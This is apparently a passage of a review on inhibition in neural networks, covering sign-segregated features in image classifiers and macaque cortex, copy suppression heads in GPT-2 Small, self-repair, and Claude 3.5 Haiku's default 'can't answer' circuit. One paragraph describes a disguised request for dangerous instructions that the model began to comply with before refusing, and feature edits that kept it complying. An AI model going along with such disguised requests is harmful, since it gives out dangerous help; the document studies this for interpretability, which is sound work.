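The segregation extends beyond the output layer to intermediate layers. There, the channels with the most consistently positive outgoing weights responded to localised, object-like features, and those with the most consistently negative weights responded to dispersed background features. The pattern also appeared in networks trained without labels. It was stronger in adversarially robust networks, which are trained to keep their answers despite small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

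The pattern disappeared in networks whose activation functions let negative values through. This is expected, at least for a function such as tanh, where tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. A unit for objects could therefore have negative outgoing weights just as easily as positive ones, so nothing in training favours sorting features by sign.

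### Which sign matters more

Removing the positive inputs changed the preferred images more than removing the negative ones did. This seems to conflict with Hamblin and colleagues' claim that negative weights are critical for building selective features. It might also seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' proof that networks without negative weights cannot approximate every function.

The findings conflict mostly because the groups measured different things. A search for the image that excites a unit most tends to avoid anything that inhibits it, so by the end the negative inputs are mostly inactive and removing them changes little. In the arch detector above, the best image is an arch with or without the negative weights. Without them, though, the detector also fires at full strength for an arch and a cup together. The positive weights largely determine which image excites a unit most,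 and the negative weights determine what else can activate it, which a study of preferred images measures much less well.

A more direct comparison would remove inputs of one sign and count misses and false alarms on ordinary photographs. Removing positive inputs should mostly cause misses, and removing negative inputs should mostly cause false alarms. If false alarms stayed rare without the negative inputs, that would count against Hamblin and colleagues. If they became common, the small changes in the preferred images would be weak evidence of how much the network depends on inhibition.

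Pruning offers some indirect evidence. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez's (2022) pruning method ignored whether connections were positive or negative, so it could delete more of one kind than the other. Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, pruned AlexNet's positive and negative connections separately to keep them balanced. They extracted one circuit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The circuits needed 6 per cent of the original network and were 2 per cent more accurate than it.

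On average, the circuits kept about 93 per cent of the weights in the first layer but only 5.2 per cent in the sixth, which is fully connected. The fully connected layers contain most of AlexNet's weights, so the overall figure of 6 per cent mainly reflects deletions in those layers. The circuits for different categories also shared few connections in the sixth layer, where the median connection appeared in only three of the 1,000 circuits.

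This fits the view that both signs matter, but Andrade and colleagues also changed how the method divides the pruning between layers. The abstract gives the combined improvement from both changes, so the balance between signs may account for only part of it. The interpretation also depends on how they measured accuracy. A circuit for "goldfish" that had lost some inhibition might recognise more goldfish but also mistake more oranges for them, and it would appear more accurate in a test using only photographs of goldfish.

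### Comparison with the visual cortex

Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce did a similar analysis on monkeys. They searched for the preferred images of neurons in three areas of the visual cortex, V1, V4 and IT, which run roughly from early to late in visual processing. They then fitted linear models that predicted each neuron's responses from the units that feed an image classifier's output layer. Removing positive inputs from these models changed the preferred images more than removing negative ones did. The most consistently positive units had localised features, and the most consistently negative ones had larger, more dispersed features.

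Consistent signs have some precedent in models of this kind. *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex* (2018) used a network with 16 shared features to describe many V1 neurons. For 11 of those features, over 90 per cent of the non-zero weights to the neurons had the same sign.

However, the signs in such models are those of the fitted weights, not of connections in the brain. A neuron could get a negative weight from a "grass" unit because inhibitory cells respond to grass, or because grass reduces the excitation the neuron receives from elsewhere. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce therefore also tested a prediction of their account in the animals. When they cleared the background around a neuron's preferred feature, the neuron responded more strongly, which they attribute to reduced inhibition. The response could also increase if suppression grows with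 the total amount of detail in view, whatever that detail shows. Comparing responses to equally detailed backgrounds that show different things would help distinguish these explanations.

In a ReLU network, the most inhibiting image reveals little because the output cannot go below zero. Many neurons in the brain fire at a moderate rate even when little is in view, so inhibition can lower their activity as visibly as excitation can raise it. Gondur and colleagues studied this in V4, using recordings from 219 neurons and models trained to predict their responses. For each neuron, they searched 500,000 images for those its model predicted would suppress it most, then showed them to a monkey. The responses were typically near the 5th percentile of responses to randomly chosen images, and below the response to a blank grey screen. The suppressing images were about as vivid and specific as the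 ones that excited the neurons.

People predicted the responses of V4 models best when they had seen both the most exciting and the most suppressing images, whereas for ResNet50 units, adding the suppressing images had not helped. The difference may come from the ReLU. Training never pushes a ResNet50 unit to develop a meaningful lower extreme, but the cells that receive a V4 neuron's signals can respond to a drop in its firing.

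These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that objects generally excite neurons and backgrounds inhibit them. Gondur and colleagues compared the exciting and suppressing images on 34 visual properties, including contrast and high and low spatial frequency. The two sets of images differed greatly for individual neurons, but across the population each property was about as likely to suppress as to excite. If positive inputs generally carried low frequencies, the two sets should have differed consistently on that property. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because properties measured over a whole image may not show whether a feature is concentrated in one place or spread across the background.

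*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, a 2026 paper in eLife, describes similar pairs of exciting and suppressing features in macaques and mice. The features that suppress one neuron often excite others in the same area, which again suggests that inhibition does not come from a fixed class of features. A reviewer, who was satisfied with the revised paper, had pointed out that it remained unclear what these axes of inhibition are and how they arise. Recordings of firing rates cannot show how they arise, since a neuron may fire less because inhibitory cells are acting on it or because its excitatory inputs have stopped firing.

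## Copy suppression: an attention head in GPT-2 that lowers the score of repeated words

Suppression is easier to trace in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can alter a single path between two components and measure the effect. One of the most closely studied examples is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. Researchers noticed it in 2022 because it seemed to lower the score of the right answer.

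*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives the indirect object a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. A simple procedure for the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do roughly this.

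Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along one path, such as the direct path from the head to the logits. If the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John" shrank, that path had been helping. They called the three most helpful heads, all in the last few layers, name movers because these heads attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its score. The same substitution widened the gap for two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer number, then head number, both counted from zero), which meant that these heads had been lowering the score of the correct name.

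### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues had shown in 2021 that an attention head's weights divide into two parts that can be studied separately. The first part, W_QK, determines where the head looks. For the current position and each available position s, it gives a score

score(current, s) = x_current · W_QK x_s

where each x is the residual stream vector at that position. The vector on the left supplies the query and the one on the right supplies the key. Softmax turns the scores into proportions a1, a2, ... that add up to 1. The second part, W_OV, determines what the head writes at the current position:

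a1 W_OV x1 + a2 W_OV x2 + ...

To interpret W_OV, we can multiply it by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that turns vectors into logits. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. Each entry shows how attending to one token changes the logit of another. The diagonal entries show how attending to a token changes its own logit, so a head with a positive diagonal copies what it attends to. Using a related statistic, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in one small model were mainly copying.

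A head with a negative diagonal lowers the score of whatever it attends to. As with other effects on logits, relabelling can't reverse this sign. But no individual weight contains the sign, because W_OV is the product of two matrices. Counting the negative weights in either matrix would therefore not reveal what the head does.

Wang and colleagues tested the heads by passing names through only the writing part of each head. For the name movers, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the writing part, heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98 per cent on the same measure, and an average head scored 12 per cent. They called these two heads negative name movers and guessed that the heads might help the model "hedge" against confident mistakes.

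### Two ways to hold back a name

The circuit also has to stop the name movers from copying "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 do this by changing which words the name movers attend to. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' input to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called the four heads S-inhibition heads, with S for the subject, John. "Inhibition" refers to this effect on attention, not to the sign of any weight.

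This differs from what the negative name movers do. Suppose, for example, a name mover adds 10 times its attention to a name's logit, and a negative name mover subtracts 5 times its own attention.

| Head | Attention to Mary | Attention to John | Change in Mary's logit | Change in John's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover without S-inhibition | 0.4 | 0.4 | +4 | +4 |
| Name mover with S-inhibition | 0.7 | 0.1 | +7 | +1 |
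| Negative name mover | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3 | −0.5 |

S-inhibition lowers John's score without any head subtracting from it directly. It also raises Mary's score, because most of the attention taken from John goes to Mary. The negative name mover acts directly on the logits, mostly by lowering Mary's score.

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John". Their output includes both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. They get the position from earlier heads that detect repetition. If this is right, repeating "Mary" as well should make the model err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The model then scored the wrong name higher 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When they inserted an extra mention of "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent,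 so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors.

A newer method supports this account without substituting anything. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, run the model once, hold its attention proportions and neuron activations fixed, and trace credit for the output back through the components. In each of 100 of these sentences, an S-inhibition head was among the sources of the name movers' queries, with a median rank of first, compared with tenth on the key side. Both methods therefore indicate that the suppression goes through the name movers' query weights.

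Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in five Pythia models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how much each "John" in the sentence contributes to predicting "John" over "Mary". The second mention contributed less than the first in every model. In three of the five, it counted against "John" even though the first mention supported it, and its contribution reached −39.6 per cent of the total positive credit in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model the second mention contributed +3.4 per cent, so the suppression there seems weaker than in the next smaller and next larger models tested.

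The Pythia comparison measures contributions from tokens and does not identify the heads responsible. Contribution also differs from causal effect. In GPT-2 Small, heads in the first layer had large measured contributions even for sentences with no repeated name, so they seem to be more a constant background than part of this circuit.

### The three steps of copy suppression

The negative name movers remained unexplained until *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined head 10.7, written L10H7 in the paper, on ordinary web text. The paper describes the head's main role in three steps. First, earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared. For example, they predict "love" after "All's fair in love and". Second, L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love". Third, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations more likely, including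 the correct one, "war".

Other examples come from the web text. In a passage about easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the earlier layers predict another "Adobe" right after "Adobe", and suppressing it helps the model predict "passwords". Where the text reads "cocaine and alcohol", the head suppresses a second "cocaine" after "and".

To see how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues randomly sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that L10H7 affects most, which account for half of the reduction in loss it produces. Of the sampled predictions, 80 per cent met three conditions, one for each step: a token from the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions before the head acted, that token received the head's highest or second-highest attention, and its logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

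The same pattern appears in the weights. McDougall and colleagues computed the table for the head's writing part, using each token's vector after the model's first MLP layer, which represents the token better in GPT-2 Small than its raw embedding. For 84.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the ten that the head lowered most. The least suppressed tokens were mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "in". This makes sense if the head corrects copying, because one occurrence of "the" is little reason to predict another.

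To find the word to suppress, the head has to match a prediction with an earlier word. For each token, the researchers compared the vector that stands for predicting it, through W_QK, with every token in the vocabulary. The best match was the same token 95.7 per cent of the time. However, GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, so the head might only be matching identical words. The researchers tested this by replacing the predicted token with the token at the current position, and the match became much weaker. The head therefore responds to a word that the model is about to repeat, not just to one that has occurred twice.

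### What 76.9 per cent means

A head's weights can show what it would do under ideal conditions, but not how much of its actual behaviour that explains. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained.

They restricted the writing part by keeping only what the head writes against the token it attends to. If it attends to "love", for example, they kept the part of its output that lowers "love" and deleted the rest. They restricted the looking part by keeping only the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced what the head wrote from the others with an average. Then they calculated

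share explained = 1 − D_restricted / D_removed

Here D is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical. D_restricted is the value of D with the restricted head, and D_removed is its value when an average replaces everything the head writes to the logits. The result was 76.9 per cent, the basis for the paper's claim that copy suppression makes up at least that much of the head's role.

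Some of the remaining 23.1 per cent is probably a looser kind of copy suppression. Restricting only where the head attends preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect, and restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1 per cent, so most of the shortfall comes from what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 often suppresses a related word more than the word it attends to. Attending to "prisons" can lower the score of "prison", and attending to "Wrap" can lower that of "wrapping". In 42 per cent of the cases they examined, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but was not first, and in 90 per cent of those the most suppressed token was related to it. The ablation removes most of this suppression of related words, which seems to be a broader form of the same behaviour.

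How the head chooses where to attend is less well understood than you would think from the 95.2 per cent figure, because that ablation reuses the head's real attention and only filters it. When the researchers instead recalculated attention from the predicted token's direction alone, they recovered 25 per cent of the head's effect. Including related words and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 per cent. Some other signal in the residual stream must help set the head's attention, but the researchers don't know what it represents. They say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses copying, or how strongly.

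The 76.9 per cent also depends on the measure, and falls to 45 per cent if we take the size of the change in loss on each prediction, regardless of direction. The same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so a fairly high score is not specific to copy suppression, although L10H7 scored highest. The figure is best seen as a good result on one test, and the evidence from the weights makes the copy suppression interpretation more convincing than the figure would alone.

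### Harmful on one task, useful overall

Copy suppression explains why L10H7 looked harmful in the 2022 study. The name movers correctly predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. L10H7 does the same to "love" after "All's fair in love and", where repeating the word would be a mistake.

A calculation shows how such a head can help overall. The loss on a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Suppose there are only two candidates, and copying puts the repeated word 3 logits ahead, which gives it a probability of 95 per cent. A suppressing head then reduces the lead to 1 logit.

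| Lead of the repeated word | Loss if the repeated word is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

Suppression worsens the prediction by 0.26 when the copy is right and improves it by 1.74 when the copy is wrong, so it helps on average if the copy is wrong more than about 13 per cent of the time. In the sentences about Mary and John, copying "Mary" is always right, so a researcher who studies only those sentences sees suppression only make predictions worse.

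L10H7 lowers GPT-2 Small's average loss on ordinary text, though it makes individual predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, by McDougall and colleagues' measure, while most heads increase it.

McDougall and colleagues also write that removing the head's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident. This conflicts with their statement that the head reduces overconfidence, because removing such a head should make the model more overconfident. If the head reduces overconfidence, that fits the 2022 guess about hedging. But better calibration could be a side effect of a head that formed for another reason, such as correcting crude copying by earlier layers.

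A third possibility is that the head counteracts the current token's tendency to predict itself, which arises because GPT-2 Small uses one matrix for both input and output. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. They also point out that the reason a head forms early in training may differ from the way it lowers the loss at the end.

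### Removing a head also changes what suppresses it

In the 2022 study, Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, and the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had started to copy the name. Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Copy suppression causes some of it. In an example with invented numbers, a name mover adds 3 to Mary's logit and a later head subtracts half of whatever the name mover added.

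| Condition | Name mover | Suppressing head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Name mover removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name mover removed, suppressing head held fixed | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The name mover contributed 3 to the total, but removing it lowers the total by only 1.5, because the suppressing head then has nothing to suppress. Ablation therefore understates the name mover's direct contribution by half.

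In GPT-2 Small, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 per cent of the self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. Both heads normally attended more to "Mary", but when the researchers replaced the signal from the name movers, they attended almost equally to the two names. By contrast, the backup heads attend more to the name, and copy it, when the name movers are gone, because the name movers' output normally prevents this.

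In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing one attention layer made another compensate, even in models trained without dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This counts against Wang and colleagues' guess that self-repair came from dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the model's most likely token, so attention heads are not the only components that do this.

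Some self-repair needs no other component to respond at all. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the correct token's logit as

change = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

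where r is the old divisor divided by the new one. Suppose that the original logit is 15, the head directly contributes 0.5, and r is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. A 2 per cent change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. They removed single heads from several models on general text and found that self-repair was common but incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes self-repair more than made up for the missing head, so the model did better without that head. No fixed correction factor could therefore turn an ablation result into a head's true contribution.

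Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, try to separate the two by holding some later components at their normal values, as in the last row of the table. In the usual test on the sentences about Mary and John, the backup heads as a group scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, the reverse of their actual roles. With later components held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60, averaged over different choices of which components to hold.

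The drawback is that this puts the model in a state it would not reach by itself, in which a head suppresses a prediction that has not been made. The usual test measures what the model would lose without a head, while the new one comes closer to measuring what the head normally contributes. Researchers who want to disable a behaviour therefore need the usual test, and those who want to understand the circuit need the new one.

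Vaidyanathan and colleagues also built a method that searches for important groups of heads, and tested it on five tasks in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one setting per model, its average score for how much removing the chosen heads damaged the task was 0.65, barely above the 0.64 for ranking heads one at a time. On Llama, the largest of the three, it took about 15 minutes instead of 97. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed made results worse on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved only the measure that penalises damage to other tasks. Starting with large groups of heads and gradually shrinking them improved results on all three models.

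## A default refusal that is switched off when Claude recognises a name

Copy suppression lowers the scores of particular words. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model that Anthropic released in October 2024, suppression also seems to affect whether the model answers a question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features that favour apologising for not knowing the answer. These features are active by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar names inhibit them.

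### How an attribution graph is made

The evidence comes from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features contribute to a model's output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

They begin by replacing the model's MLP neurons with features that are easier to interpret. For this they train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the output of every MLP layer. Each of its features reads the residual stream x at one layer:

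activity = JumpReLU(e · x)

Here e is the feature's list of weights. JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The feature then contributes to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises activating many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

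The imitation has a reconstruction error of about 22 per cent, so for the prompt they want to study, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features miss but have no interpretation. They also fix the attention proportions, and the numbers that the model divides by when it rescales the residual stream, at their original values. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may not compute it in the same way.

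With all this fixed, a feature's input is a simple sum. The edge from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of s, and w(s → t) adds up the weights along all the direct paths between them, including paths through attention. The edges into t add up to its input sum. Since activity is never negative, a negative edge always means inhibition. When an 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, features related to basketball have positive edges to the score of "basketball" and negative edges to the score of "football".

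Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that have the least influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. To calculate influence, they either take the absolute value of every edge or set negative edges to zero, then scale the edges into each node so that they add to 1. Suppose the edges into a feature are +1, +0.5 and −1. Setting negative edges to zero gives the inhibitory edge no influence. Taking absolute values gives it 40 per cent, but the score no longer shows whether the edge supports or opposes the output.

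Finally, the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". They prefer groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction, since otherwise a group's excitation and inhibition would be mixed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They publish the successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The circuit for familiar names is therefore good evidence that such a mechanism exists, but we can infer little from it about how many of the model's refusals depend on that mechanism.

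### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

When the researchers gave the model "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it continued with "Pickleball". A guess is reasonable here because the model's original training rewarded plausible continuations, and such a sentence usually ends with a sport. But when they asked for Batkin's sport in a dialogue with an assistant, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him. Later training discourages made-up answers in dialogues, so the researchers looked for a circuit that prevents them.

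The graph for the first token of the apology shows two competing pathways. Features related to sport raise the scores of the names of sports, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the score of the apology. Features that are active in almost any dialogue between a human and an assistant excite the "can't answer" features, which is why they seem to be on by default. "Unknown name" features excite them further. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both excite the "unknown name" features, so a name apparently counts as unknown until something indicates otherwise.

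When the question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weaker or inactive. Features for Jordan excite "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features. The model answers "Basketball", supported by features specific to Jordan and by more general ones that favour any sport.

Inhibition is useful here because unfamiliar names have little in common except that the model does not recognise them. Positive weights from recognition features could not detect this lack of recognition, so "unknown" is the circuit's default, and recognition features suppress it through negative weights.

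A small model of the circuit, with invented weights, makes the reading easier to test:

unknown = ReLU(1 − known)

can't answer = ReLU(1 + unknown − 2 × known)

The 1 in the first line stands for the presence of a name, and the 1 in the second for the dialogue format. Suppose the model refuses when "can't answer" is above 1. The last two rows show what happens if we set one of the values ourselves.

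| Case | Known | Unknown | Sum for "can't answer" | Can't answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar name | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| Slightly familiar name | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Answers |
| Famous name | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Answers |
| Famous name, "known" set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| Famous name, "unknown" set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Answers |

### Changing the features

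Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

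Both results fit the reading, but another did not. Activating the "unknown name" features on the question about Jordan was not enough to make the model refuse. One possible reason, suggested by the last row of the table, is that the "known" features were still inhibiting "can't answer" directly. The small model would refuse only if "unknown" rose above 2, more than twice its normal maximum.

The researchers had to make most of their interventions very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggested to them that they had found only part of the mechanism. If they had found all of it, changing the features by as much as they naturally differ between the two prompts should have been enough to swap the responses.

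Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is also automatic. The researchers hold the model's activity at chosen values up to a certain layer, so the effects on features before that layer have to match the graph's direct effects. They consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence because those changes are not forced to match the graph. They also named and grouped the features before measuring the interventions' effects, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results.

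### How a familiar name can lead to a made-up answer

When the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous in his field, but he did not write it. The model was also asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, and replied that it could not confidently name one.

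On the question about Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active. When the researchers activated them, the "can't answer" features became weaker and the model made up a paper. Stronger activation had a stronger effect. On the question about Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were already active, though less than they had been for Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and eventually the model refused.

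The model therefore seems to have recognised Karpathy's name well enough to switch off the refusal, even though it could not name one of his papers. His case resembles the slightly familiar name in the table. Recognising a name is a reasonable sign of knowing what made the person famous, but a poor sign of knowing details about them. Once the refusal is off, features for Karpathy's field can still favour a plausible title.

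If this reading is right, made-up answers should be most common for names that the model recognises but has learned few facts about. Lindsey and colleagues studied one natural example, so we don't know how much of the model's false information comes from this circuit. They also say it's unclear whether the features reflect any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge, or just a guess based on how familiar the name is.

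### Why a graph misses the inhibition that works best

An ordinary attribution graph of either question about sport would miss much of this circuit. On the question about Batkin, the "known" features are inactive, so all their edges are zero, however negative their weights are. On the question about Jordan, the "known" features are active, but any "can't answer" feature they have completely suppressed is inactive. It has no effect on the output, so the graph leaves it out, along with all the inhibition it receives.

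A graph shows inhibition between features best when the inhibition is only partial, as it was for Karpathy. In the table's second row, "can't answer" has a value of 0.5, so a graph could include it and show its inputs of +1, +0.5 and −1. Similarly, the maximally tense images that Hamblin and colleagues used for image classifiers involve both excitation and inhibition.

Inhibition of an output score is easier to see, because the score still has a value after something lowers it. Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that become active just before a particular word but lower that word's score. One lowered the score of "Austin" when it was the likely next word, much as copy suppression lowers the score of a repeated word. They suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know why there are so many.

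Ameisen and colleagues list this problem among their method's limitations. The method assumes that only active features matter, and they give the "can't answer" features as a case where the inactivity needs explaining. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but this gives up some of the method's main advantage, its ability to reveal mechanisms nobody thought to look for.

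Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so it is hard to know which to add. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one of the two. This works well if someone can think of the right comparison. When the model should have refused but did not, the natural comparison is a similar prompt that it does refuse.

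Ameisen and colleagues also suggest looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed. In the small model, "can't answer" passes this test for a famous name, because removing "known" raises its sum from −1 to 2. But the test can miss a feature that has two inhibitors. If "known answer" and "known entity" each subtracted 2, the sum would be −3. Removing only one of them would raise the sum to −1, or to 0 if "unknown" also rose to 1, so "can't answer" would stay inactive. The real circuit has several features of each kind, so a search may have to remove whole groups.

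Weights would seem to offer a way around this, because a negative weight exists whether or not either feature is active. But most of the weights between millions of features are interference, and researchers need some way to filter them. One that Ameisen and colleagues use multiplies each weight V by a measure of how often the features are active together:

adjusted weight = V × average of a(s)a(t) / average of a(t)

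If s always silences t, at least one of their activities is zero on every input, so the average of their product is zero and so is the adjusted weight. A perfect inhibitor is therefore missing from the adjusted weights, just as it is from the graph. The same adjustment correctly removes a large negative weight between two features that never occur together anyway, such as one for Chinese poetry and one for computer code. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know whether t would have been active without s, and we can't learn that from how often they occur together.

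The measure that Turner, Wu and Batson used in their tiny language model largely avoids this, because removing a weight that keeps a feature silent raises the feature's activity from zero. But the measure takes far more computation than looking at active features, and it has the same difficulty with two inhibitors that can replace each other.

Anthropic released software that makes attribution graphs for models with publicly available weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, the software calculates the direct effects of each "non-zero" feature, so by default its graphs also leave out features that something has silenced. Users can set features to any value, which lets them test an inactive feature once they have found it.

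### Suppression through attention

Fixing the attention proportions hides other kinds of suppression. In GPT-2 Small, the S-inhibition heads suppress a repeated name by changing where later heads attend. An attribution graph would show what the later heads copied, but not why they attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

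In a harder case, Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for dangerous instructions. The model began to comply, then refused in its next sentence, which started with "However". Features for the beginning of a new sentence seemed to make that word more likely. Setting them to zero while keeping attention fixed mostly removed "However", and the model refused directly instead. When the researchers set the same features to zero but let attention change in response, the model went on complying. The refusal itself therefore depended on these features, but the test with attention fixed showed only their effect on its wording.

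To add attention to the graph, Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining each attention score in terms of pairs of features, since the score is a sum of terms that each involve one feature from the current position and one from the position being read. A negative term would mean that the pair reduces attention to that position. The drawback is that 235 active features at each position could give about 55,000 pairs for a single head and a single pair of positions. Several heads may also do the same thing, in which case studying only one could be misleading.

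### Removing an answer is easier than installing one

Because the graphs describe a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues treat them as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. But a large enough change to almost any part of a network will disturb its output, so an intervention that makes an answer less likely does not by itself show that the chosen features were responsible in the way the graph suggests.

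In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) used a language model to write short prompts about the concepts in a graph, measured which words activated each feature, and sorted the features into groups by fixed rules. The first version left causal tests for later work. A 2026 revision, written with Gonçalo Paulo, tried to replace one answer with another in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google.

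Given "the state containing Fort Wayne", for example, the model should name Indianapolis, the capital of Indiana. To make it name Saint Paul instead, the researchers set the features for Indiana and its capital to −2 times their original values and amplified the features for Minnesota and its capital by a factor of 20. They did the same with book authors, company founders and painters. As a control, they repeated each intervention with random features, using the same number in each layer and none from the labelled groups.

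In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, but they rarely produced the new answer. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the new answer appeared, after a search for the best amplification strength.

| Subject | Labelled features, all groups | Labelled features, best groups for each pair | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
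| State capitals | 43.1 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Authors | 15.6 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founders | 25.8 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Painters | 11.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The first and last columns are the fairest comparison, because the middle column also benefits from trying several combinations of groups. Even so, the labelled features did much better than random ones in every subject. If the researchers had measured only the loss of the original answer, they would have concluded the labels were no better than chance, and usually worse.

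The difference makes sense, since more changes will damage a calculation than will turn it into a particular different one. One experiment tried to change the model's answer from the founder of the company behind Windows to the founder of Oculus. The model stopped giving the original answer, but it favoured "Rift", an Oculus product, over "Palmer", the founder's first name. The researchers suggest that the "company" features actually represented products. Suppressing the original answer had seemed to work, so the mistake was revealed only by the model's failure to produce the right new answer.

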